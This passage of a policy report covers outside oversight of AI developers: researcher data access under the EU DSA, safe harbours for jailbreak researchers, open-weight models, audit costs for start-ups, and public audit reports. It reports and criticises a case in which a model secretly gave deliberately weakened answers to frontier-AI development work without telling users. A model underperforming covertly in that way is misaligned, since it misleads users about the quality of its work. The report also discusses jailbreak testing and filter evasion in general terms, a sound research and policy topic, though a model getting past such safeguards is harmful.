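Other applicants have not done noticeably better. The European Commission counted 49 applications by May 19 (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Bruns (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, 2026) reports that a keynote speaker told a conference in September that regulators had still not approved any applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) write that the campaign group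 AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch says only that it has made a request.

The simpler route to public data is quicker, but whether researchers get access depends on the company. Bruns notes elsewhere that X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The European Commission has since fined X for breaking the law, so the Commission can punish a company that obstructs researchers. No regulator has yet had to punish a company for obstructing access to internal data.

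Article 40 will soon apply to one AI company, OpenAI. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers will then be able to ask, for example, how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function and that it's unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. Article 40 gives access to data, so it probably won't protect someone who jailbreaks a model or help someone who wants to examine its weights.

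Slow decisions would be an even bigger problem for frontier AI. The Irish regulator took about 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to reject Goanta and Iamnitchi's request, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. An AI version of Article 40 would need much faster decisions for low-risk requests, or a duty to keep old models available until researchers have finished studying them.

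### Criminals who pose as researchers

The obvious objection is that people who want to misuse a model will say they are doing research. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen forty times could be testing the safeguards or trying to get past them, and the prompts might look the same.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects people based on what they do, whatever they call themselves. Researchers have to obey the law, respect privacy, avoid damaging systems, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time. If a dispute reaches court, they have to show that they met these conditions. A thief who used a jailbreak to rob a bank would have broken the law, so the company could still sue and prosecutors could still bring charges.

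This argument is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because a judge can look at what the person did, but less so for the technical one. A company has to decide whether to close an account before it knows what the user will do, and if it waits, a criminal gets more attempts. The danger has also grown since 2024. OpenAI now rates some of its models Critical in cybersecurity, and a successful jailbreak of one of them could do far more harm than a jailbreak of GPT-4.

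Longpre and colleagues propose two ways for companies to tell researchers from criminals. An independent organisation can approve researchers before they start, or the company can suspend suspicious accounts and offer a fair appeal afterwards. The second is enough for most subjects. A researcher studying bias or bad medical advice loses little from a two-day suspension if a person then reads the appeal and restores the account. For biological weapons and advanced hacking, approval should come first, much as OpenAI already checks the identity of security professionals who want fewer refusals. Some honest researchers would have to wait, and a few would give up, but letting anonymous users make unlimited attempts would be worse.

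### What researchers can do with open weights

Researchers who download an open-weight model avoid most of these problems. They can run it on their own computers, where no company can watch the tests or close their account. Longpre and colleagues found that this was one reason so much early safety research used Meta's Llama models. They still face some legal risk, because a licence can impose conditions. Llama 2's, for instance, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits.

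Open weights also give researchers white-box access, which hardly any company gives outsiders to its closed models. Researchers can compare a model before and after its safety training if the developer has released both versions. Because the file never changes, another team can repeat the experiment on the same model years later. The results also aren't distorted by a hidden filter.

But an open-weight model isn't completely open. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components, including its weights, training data, system prompts and operating records. A developer can publish the weights and keep the rest secret. Researchers may then be able to show that a model has a bias, but not to find the training documents that caused it or learn how many people it has affected.

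The same components explain why a result from an open model may not hold for a closed one. The companies may have used different training data and safety methods, and a closed product usually has extra protections. Suppose an attack works on an open model 60% of the time. If a closed model has the same weakness, but a filter stops 95% of the attacks that get past the model, the attack will work on the closed product only 3% of the time (60% × 5%). The closed model could also be more dangerous, because it may be better at carrying out the task once an attack succeeds. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, some abilities may not exist yet in any model that outsiders can inspect directly.

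Closed models have similar designs to open ones, so it is reasonable to suspect that they share some of the same flaws. A researcher can develop a test cheaply on an open model, then try a few hundred of the most informative prompts on the closed product, though even those may break the company's terms.

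## Effects on small firms and competition

Start-ups are in much the same position as uninvited researchers. Many depend on models that larger companies own, and they have little say over the terms. Oversight can change what they pay and what they can use in four ways:

- Audits have fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small firm's income.
- Partners that a company or government selects get new models before their rivals do.
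- A developer can use its safeguards to cut off customers who compete with it.
- Governments can restrict the open-weight models that small firms build on.

### The same audit bill for small and large firms

An auditor has to learn how a model works and attack its safeguards whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The table shows the cost of this work as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for firms that earn less than $500 million. It uses a hypothetical cost of $1 million a year for every developer, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-2 audit.

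| Annual revenue | Share without the exemption | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.2% | 0 |
| $501 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the audit costs the smallest firm 250 times as large a share of revenue as it costs the largest. If the smallest firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the audit costs half of that profit. The largest firm's audit would probably cost more because it has more models and staff to examine, but even a $10 million bill would be only 0.2% of its revenue.

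A small firm might respond to the cost of an audit by raising prices, hiring fewer engineers or selling itself to a larger competitor. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer doing so in 2026, probably because so few have had to buy an audit. Legislators are trying to prevent these effects, and the FRONTIER Act would set duties according to the developer's size. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor, Scott Franklin, who wants smaller innovators to build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

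### What a revenue threshold misses

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A threshold like this fully spares start-ups the cost of those duties. The cost of an audit alone is too small to stop a company from growing past the threshold, but the cost of a whole package of duties might. If the package cost $20 million, a company would spend 4% of its revenue on it in the year it crossed the threshold.

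The larger problem is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A $500 million threshold would leave out:

- a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has hardly any sales
- a developer that gives away a powerful open-weight model, which millions of people might use without paying
- a small firm that takes someone else's open-weight model and trains away its refusals

The FRONTIER Act would tie coverage to spending on AI research and development, which should cover well-funded laboratories. It could still miss a developer that cheaply copies a stronger model through "distillation", which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. In *Cut Off*, Leicht cites reports that distillation partly explains the success of companies such as DeepSeek, which he puts six to nine months behind the frontier.

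A threshold based on what a model can do would cover all of these cases, but somebody would have to test small firms' models to find out which ones it covered. That testing would bring back some of the cost that the exemption removed.

### Early access for selected partners

The Glasswing partners that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 gained a head start on their competitors as well as on attackers. Leicht describes cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments reading the partner list and finding only a limited selection of US corporations.

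Suppose two firms check other companies' software for flaws, and only one has access to Mythos. That firm can find more flaws in the same time, so it can charge less or promise more. Customers have a good reason to switch to it, even if the other firm has better staff.

Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on June 9, but it did little to help the excluded firm. Fable passed cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a security start-up that paid for Fable got the older model's help with the work it sells. Biotechnology firms had a similar problem, since Fable also passed on most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic said its own protein designers had done parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5, and it planned to give a small number of outside researchers similar access.

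Most other businesses lost little, because more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the older model. The route to full access also improved in November, when Anthropic invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No public figures seem to show how many small firms have applied, or whether firms without access lost customers.

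Leicht expects access to frontier models to become more selective for three reasons: developers' fear of misuse and distillation, a shortage of computing power, and government control. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but each additional user of a frontier model takes up chips that could serve someone else. When chips are short, a developer therefore has less reason to want small customers.

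He also argues that the best models keep getting more expensive, even though older capabilities get cheaper. Anthropic's prices are some evidence against this. Mythos 5 was about as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better, and cost less than half as much. Version 5.2 cuts the price again, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. But the price per token doesn't show what a whole task costs, and firms that aren't allowed to buy a model don't benefit from its lower price.

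Government involvement, as in GPT-5.6's limited preview, could make access even harder. Leicht fears that the few start-ups on an approved list will be those that can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

### Cutting off customers who compete

The clearest case of a safeguard aimed at rivals was in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and it lasted about two days. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that when Fable 5 detected work on frontier AI development, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers began objecting within hours. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. By June 11, it had changed the safeguard so that Opus answered these requests instead.

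Anthropic justified the limits on safety grounds. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that automatic enforcement would stop the customers most willing to break them. The limits cover tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic said they should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

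Anthropic estimated that the original limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This figure is a poor measure of the effect on competition. Very few customers could ever build a frontier model, so limits that affect hardly any customers could still affect most of Anthropic's potential competitors.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research give a rough idea of how large this advantage could be. On those figures, a rival that lost all AI help but otherwise matched Anthropic would make about 1.2 years of progress in the time Anthropic made two, with both measured at the old rate. The real disadvantage should be much smaller, since the rival can still use Opus, OpenAI's models or open-weight models.

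*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its motives are partly commercial, but was wrong to hide the refusal. It is right about the secrecy, which did more damage than the restriction. A customer who is openly refused can buy another model, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend weeks looking for an error in their own work.

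The safety argument would be stronger if Anthropic made exceptions for careful rivals. An outside auditor could check a competitor's safeguards, and Anthropic could lift the limits for that competitor if its safeguards were as good as Anthropic's own. A company acting for purely commercial reasons would also block careful and careless rivals alike, so outsiders can't tell whether the motive is safety or commercial advantage.

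### Restrictions on open-weight models

In July 2026, nearly 200 American start-ups asked the Trump administration not to block access to Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that the signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

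A start-up that builds on an open-weight model can run it on rented servers and adapt it freely. After a ban, it would have to switch to another open model or buy access to a closed one, perhaps from a competitor, and redo much of its testing and fine-tuning. A ban could plausibly hurt start-ups in this way, but the figure of "hundreds" is a prediction by companies that want to keep their access to cheap models.

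Larger companies also took sides. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban on open-weight models. These positions all fit the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

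### A game-theoretic model of openness rules

Some laws encourage openness. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties if they are free of charge. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out when such rules have an effect.

The game has two players. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", such as a start-up that serves hospitals, adapts it. Before they begin, a regulator sets a threshold, θ, for how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty, *p*, for keeping it less open than that. The game then has three steps:

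1. The companies bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue that depends on keeping the model closed.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model. Openness, ω, runs from almost 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The generalist can also decide not to release the model.
3. The specialist improves the model from its starting performance, α₀, to a final performance, α₁.

Revenue equals final performance. The players' payoffs are:

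Generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − *c*α₁(1 − ω) − *p* (the penalty applies only if ω is below θ)

Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − *c*α₁ω

Here ε is the reputation a generalist gains from openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model. As the model becomes more open, the generalist loses sales and spends more on documentation and safety, but the specialist pays more of the running costs. The specialist can also improve the model more cheaply, because the cost of improvement is divided by ω.

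Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist's best choice:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω]/2

If the model is half open (ω = 0.5), δ is 0.9 and *c* is 0.01, the specialist adds about 0.14 to performance, whatever the starting level. This more than doubles the performance of a weak model that starts at 0.1, but improves a strong one that starts at 1 by only 14%.

The next table applies the formulas with a threshold of 0.5 and ε of 0.1. It compares a half-open model, where δ is 0.9, with a closed model whose revenue the companies split equally. The payoffs have no real-world unit.

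| Starting performance | Closed, δ = 0.5, no penalty | Half open, δ = 0.9 | Penalty needed to keep it half open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weak) | Generalist 0.05, specialist 0.05 | Generalist 0.07, specialist 0.09 | About 0.02 |
| 1 (strong) | Generalist 0.49, specialist 0.50 | Generalist 0.06, specialist 0.58 | About 0.83 |

With the weak model, both companies gain from openness, but they can't reach a deal on their own. If the specialist agreed to δ = 0.9, the generalist could then earn 0.09 by closing the model, leaving the specialist with 0.01. The specialist would expect this and refuse the deal. A small penalty makes closing the model unprofitable, so the specialist can safely accept.

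With the strong model, openness moves money from the generalist to the specialist, and only a very large penalty makes the generalist open the model. If the regulator set a penalty of 0.3, the generalist would keep the model closed and pay the penalty. A stricter threshold would then cost the regulator more to enforce without making the model more open. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, the generalist withdraws the model, and neither company earns anything. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend penalties that depend on the model's performance.

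These results rest on strong assumptions. The model has one generalist and one specialist, measures openness on a single scale, and assumes that each further improvement costs more than the last. Because the generalist has no competitors, the model can show what happens to a start-up that builds on Llama, but not to one that competes with Meta. It also treats more openness and better performance as good, and leaves out the harm a dangerous AI model could do. Qiu and colleagues cite another model, by Xu and colleagues, in which partial openness leaves developers, specialists and consumers worse off than no openness.

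### Does caution entrench a few firms?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that if companies and governments allow open weights only for weaker models, everyone who needs the best AI must rent it from a few large companies. Customers then can't inspect the model, adapt it fully or keep their data to themselves. For example, under its data policy for Fable 5, Anthropic keeps all business customers' traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, though it promises not to train models on that data.

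The essay also points out that the same rule can be harder for open developers to obey. A law might require companies to stop dangerous uses of their models. A closed developer can ban a user, but an open one has no control over copies that other people run. Thresholds can therefore create a "regulatory cliff", where an open developer may have no clear way to comply once its model is powerful enough for the law to cover it. This could affect a lot of work built on open models. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 variants of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

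The fear of entrenchment extends beyond open weights. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown by the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others were catching up. AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

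The main argument on the other side is that nobody can undo a release. If a developer closes a model by mistake, start-ups lose some months of business, but the developer can reverse the decision. If it publishes dangerous weights by mistake, criminals can keep them forever. AI Frontiers accepts that withdrawal may be impossible, but replies that restrictions need solid evidence, and that the best models offered criminals only "negligible advantages". That position was reasonable in August 2025, but it is much weaker after the Astra models' results on the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range.

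However, this argument applies to weights that nobody has published yet. An American ban on Kimi K3 would mainly stop law-abiding start-ups from using it, since criminals could keep their copies. A government might have other reasons for a ban, such as fear of hidden backdoors, but the right response to those would be to test the model or keep it out of sensitive systems.

Nobel and colleagues think both sides wrongly treat openness as all or nothing. They want policymakers to consider each of an AI system's eight components separately. They warn that thinking only in terms of "open" and "closed" makes a complete ban seem like a normal option. They also note that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power.

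Under this approach, a government could restrict the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, but require its developer to publish information about the training data and share incident records with researchers. The government could also pay for computing power so that small firms could train safer models themselves. This gives regulators more choices and would let researchers check more of the developer's claims. The hardest case is a start-up that needs the weights. It can't build a product from documents about training data, so someone still has to decide whether the weights are too dangerous to release.

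The case for caution is stronger than the case for openness only for new models with dangerous abilities that the public can't already get elsewhere, which excludes weights already in wide circulation. AI Frontiers would accept independent evaluation before a frontier release, so the two sides already agree on one way to identify these models.

### When an audit helps a small firm

Audits could also help small firms compete. A bank may buy from OpenAI because it knows the name, while a start-up with better safeguards has no easy way to show that they are better. If the bank trusts the auditor, a favorable report can partly make up for the start-up's lack of reputation.

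The audit would pay for itself if it brought in a modest amount of new business. Suppose a firm with $20 million in revenue buys a $300,000 audit, the bottom of the range for AAL-1, and keeps 60 cents of every extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. It would need $500,000 in extra sales to break even, or 2.5% of its revenue. If the audit cost $1 million, the firm would need about $1.7 million in extra sales, or 8% of its revenue.

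An audit might also help a small firm get insurance. Insurers normally set prices using records of past losses, but a new AI company has few. An auditor's findings about its safeguards could make an insurer more willing to cover it, perhaps at a discount. The discount would be justified only if firms that pass audits cause fewer losses, and insurers don't yet have much data to check this.

There is little evidence that audits help small AI firms compete. Large companies already ask many software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's security controls, so buyers do sometimes use audits to choose suppliers. The existence of firms like Desai's suggests there is also some demand for AI assessments. But there seems to be no published study of whether an audited AI start-up wins more customers or pays less for insurance than a similar unaudited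 one.

The benefit also depends on strict auditors, because buyers will learn to ignore a certificate that careless competitors can get from a lenient auditor. If certificates work, large customers may start requiring them. Small firms would then have to pay for audits even where the law exempts them.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy addresses all four ways in which oversight can hurt small firms.

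| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | Removes the cost of compliance for small firms | Dangerous models from exempt firms |
| Subsidised audits | Makes audits affordable without exempting anyone | Staff time, and the question of who pays |
| Published access criteria | Lets small firms prepare an application | Criteria that favour large firms |
| Non-discrimination duties | Limits a developer's power over its competitors | Disputes over what counts as a safety reason |
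| Public computing | Lets small firms and researchers run and adapt models | No right to use a closed model |

Thresholds are the cheapest to run, but subsidies are better where a small firm's model could be dangerous. A levy in proportion to revenue could pay for them. Suppose five companies earn $5 billion each, 20 earn $20 million each, and every audit costs $1 million. The audits would cost $25 million in total, and the companies' combined revenue is $25.4 billion, so a levy of about 0.1% would cover them. Each small firm would pay about $20,000 instead of $1 million, and each large one about $4.9 million. The large companies would object to paying for their competitors' audits, but the levy would be a small share of their revenue. Because each company's payment would depend on its revenue, the regulator could decide whom to audit according to danger.

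Published criteria would reduce the advantage of knowing someone at the company. They would help small firms less if they depended on size. Anthropic estimates that most Glasswing partners are organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people. If it admitted only such organisations, the rule would be clear, but nearly every start-up would fail it. A developer could avoid this by reserving some places for small security firms that meet the same security standards as other participants.

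A non-discrimination duty would require a developer to offer competitors the same access as other customers unless it had a safety reason to refuse. The developer should have to produce evidence for that reason, since it knows most about the model. It should also have to disclose every restriction and say whether it applies to its own staff. An auditor could test compliance by comparing the answers to identical requests sent from a competitor's account and an ordinary customer's account. Fable's hidden limits depended on the subject of a request, not on who sent it, so this test would have exposed them only if the auditor had also compared the answers with those from a version without the limits.

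Public computing helps small firms most when suitable open-weight models exist. A start-up with free server time could adapt one for hospitals without depending on a closed developer. It would still be nowhere near able to train a frontier model, and it would gain little from the server time if the government had banned the best open-weight models. Leicht's proposal to build many more data centres would increase the supply of chips and so give developers less reason to ration access, though they might still exclude small firms on security grounds.

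## Publishing audit results

An audit can reassure customers or warn the public only if they can read the results. "Public audit" can mean several arrangements, some of which let outsiders check much more than others.

### Four kinds of public audit

The most common kind is a private audit with a published report. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to buy one every year. For example, the consultancy FTI Consulting examined whether the social network X was obeying the act, and X put the report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), on its website. Readers can see what the auditor concluded but mostly have to trust the auditor about the evidence.

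A public body can also do the audit itself. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well New York City enforces its law on hiring algorithms. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is probably the UK AI Security Institute's published testing of the Astra models, but those tests covered one ability rather than a whole company.

Researchers can score a company from public documents without its permission, but they can't see what it keeps private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers this way.

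Finally, the people a system affects can help to test it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which everyday users uncovered harmful behaviour in algorithms. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) offers only a partial example. Its 155 student participants searched employers' websites as job seekers would, to test whether applicants could find audits of hiring algorithms, but they did not test the algorithms themselves.

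### What a useful report contains

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers also need to know what might make the conclusions wrong. The table shows made-up entries for an audit of a model's safeguards against cyberattacks.

| Item | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We reviewed the safeguards." | "We tested the public model, not the version for vetted customers." |
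| Access | "We had extensive access." | "We could read the model's reasoning and switch off filters. We saw no customer logs." |
| Methods | "We used standard methods." | "Four specialists made 3,000 attempts in four weeks, and 12 succeeded." |
| Assumptions | None given | "We took the company's word that customers get the model we tested." |
| Disagreements | "The company has responded to our concerns." | "The company thinks the 12 successes were harmless. Three of us disagree, and one agrees." |
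| Conflicts of interest | "We are independent." | "The company paid us $400,000, a fifth of our income this year." |
| Expiry date | None given | "Valid until March 1, or until the model or its filters change." |

The entry on disagreements is the most likely to be cut, because auditors usually show the company a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If the company still objects, it can publish a reply next to the report.

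Conflicts of interest can arise after the work is finished, so auditors may need to update their disclosures. For example, Wan and colleagues state that their team member Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025. They add that they had already finalized the scores and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### Redacting without misleading

Suppose all 12 successful attacks in the example used the same trick, and it never failed. The company reasonably wants to remove the description of the trick so that criminals can't copy it. But if it deletes the paragraph without comment, the public will read that the filters stopped 99.6% of attacks and conclude that they work well, even though anyone who learned the trick could probably get past them every time.

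The auditor can prevent this misunderstanding without describing the method: "We removed the details of one method that beat the filters every time we tried it. Because of this method, we do not consider the safeguards adequate."

The company shouldn't decide alone what to remove from the published report, since it could call an embarrassing finding a trade secret. But the auditor may not recognise every trade secret. A sensible procedure would have the company propose each cut and give a reason from a short published list, such as danger to the public, trade secrets or personal data. The auditor would accept or reject each proposal, and an independent person would settle disputes by a fixed date.

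The contract should also let the auditor say that the public version leaves out something important and whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR could when Anthropic redacted its assessment. The company should not be able to veto that statement. If the public version would still mislead people, the auditor should be able to withdraw its name.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The board should get it directly from the auditor, so that managers can't soften it first. Every extra copy makes a leak more likely, so a regulator could read the most dangerous details at the auditor's office. The auditor could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, so that a court could later check whether the copy it obtained had been changed.

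### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tool.

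The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8 (40% ÷ 50%). Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

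Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, Wright and colleagues' students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself which group it is in. An employer with nothing on its website might:

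- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit but have decided not to post it
- send the notice to applicants by email or post
- have put the documents where the students couldn't find them

Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

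Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Failing to post an audit can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Selective publication could make the tools look better than they are. Suppose 100 employers get audits, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 45 employers with low ratios and 10 of the others don't publish, the public sees 45 audits, and only five of them (11%) have a low ratio. In Wright and colleagues' sample, 9 of 386 published ratios (about 2%) were below 0.8, which is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it.

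In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a single audit contains many ratios, but it shows that some employers publish unfavourable figures.

Gerchick and colleagues also showed how much missing data can matter. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the earlier example had another 50 applicants whose sex the auditor didn't know, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their ratio would be 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either serious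 discrimination against women or none.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. At least one used scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Employers and auditors also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive that keeps every version.

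The Comptroller's audit covered the city's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency.

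The city had therefore checked companies that published something and paid less attention to those that published nothing. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had little chance of finding any. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to set up a process for finding offenders without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

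A better law could require every employer above a certain size to file a short public statement, even if only to say that it uses no such tool, or that it uses one the law doesn't cover because a manager reads every application. A missing statement would then be a clear violation. Frontier AI has so few companies that outsiders already know which ones to watch, but a missing audit could be just as hard to interpret if a developer decides for itself whether an unreleased model needs one.

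### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose about its main model, such as the sources of its training data, the computing power it used, the results of its safety tests and how people use it. The third edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score |
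|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

The fall since 2024 is somewhat hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training but didn't in 2025, although it was still one of the three highest scorers.

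A high score means that outsiders can learn a lot about a company's models, not that the models are safe. IBM's 95, for example, doesn't mean that its model is safer than Anthropic's. If one developer reports that its model helped with half of all dangerous requests, and another reports 1%, both count as having disclosed the result. The researchers also rely on public information and the companies' own reports, so a company could in principle score well by making a false statement.

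Disclosure can still help outsiders judge safety claims. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model has a skill or has memorised the answers.

### Audits of large platforms under Article 37

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the same large platforms and search engines that are covered by the Article 40 rules on data for researchers. The auditor gives an opinion on each legal obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The European Commission receives the report, and the company publishes it, removing sensitive information if necessary.

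The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024, revealing some of the companies' internal rules. For example, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and Facebook blocks a user's content for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes this threshold as surprisingly lenient.

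Holznagel was much more critical of the auditors. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was already investigating Facebook's compliance with them. EY argued that the Commission might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. But the public probably needed a second opinion most on these provisions, and Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip them.

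EY had also agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on what the law means. It mostly used the legal text as its standard and added Meta's own definitions. This approach can make an auditor miss obvious problems. The act says users must be able to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners complained that this choice didn't last on Facebook and Instagram, but EY didn't mention the issue.

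The auditors were weakest on algorithms, the part most relevant to AI. EY checked YouTube's documents and some of its code, but expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithms. Solarova and colleagues found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They argue that financial auditing methods, which check whether a control works at one moment, suit ledgers better than algorithms that keep responding to users.

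Relying on a platform's own explanations is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts with "You commented on similar videos". Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users instead. An auditor could create accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds and record which advertisements they see.

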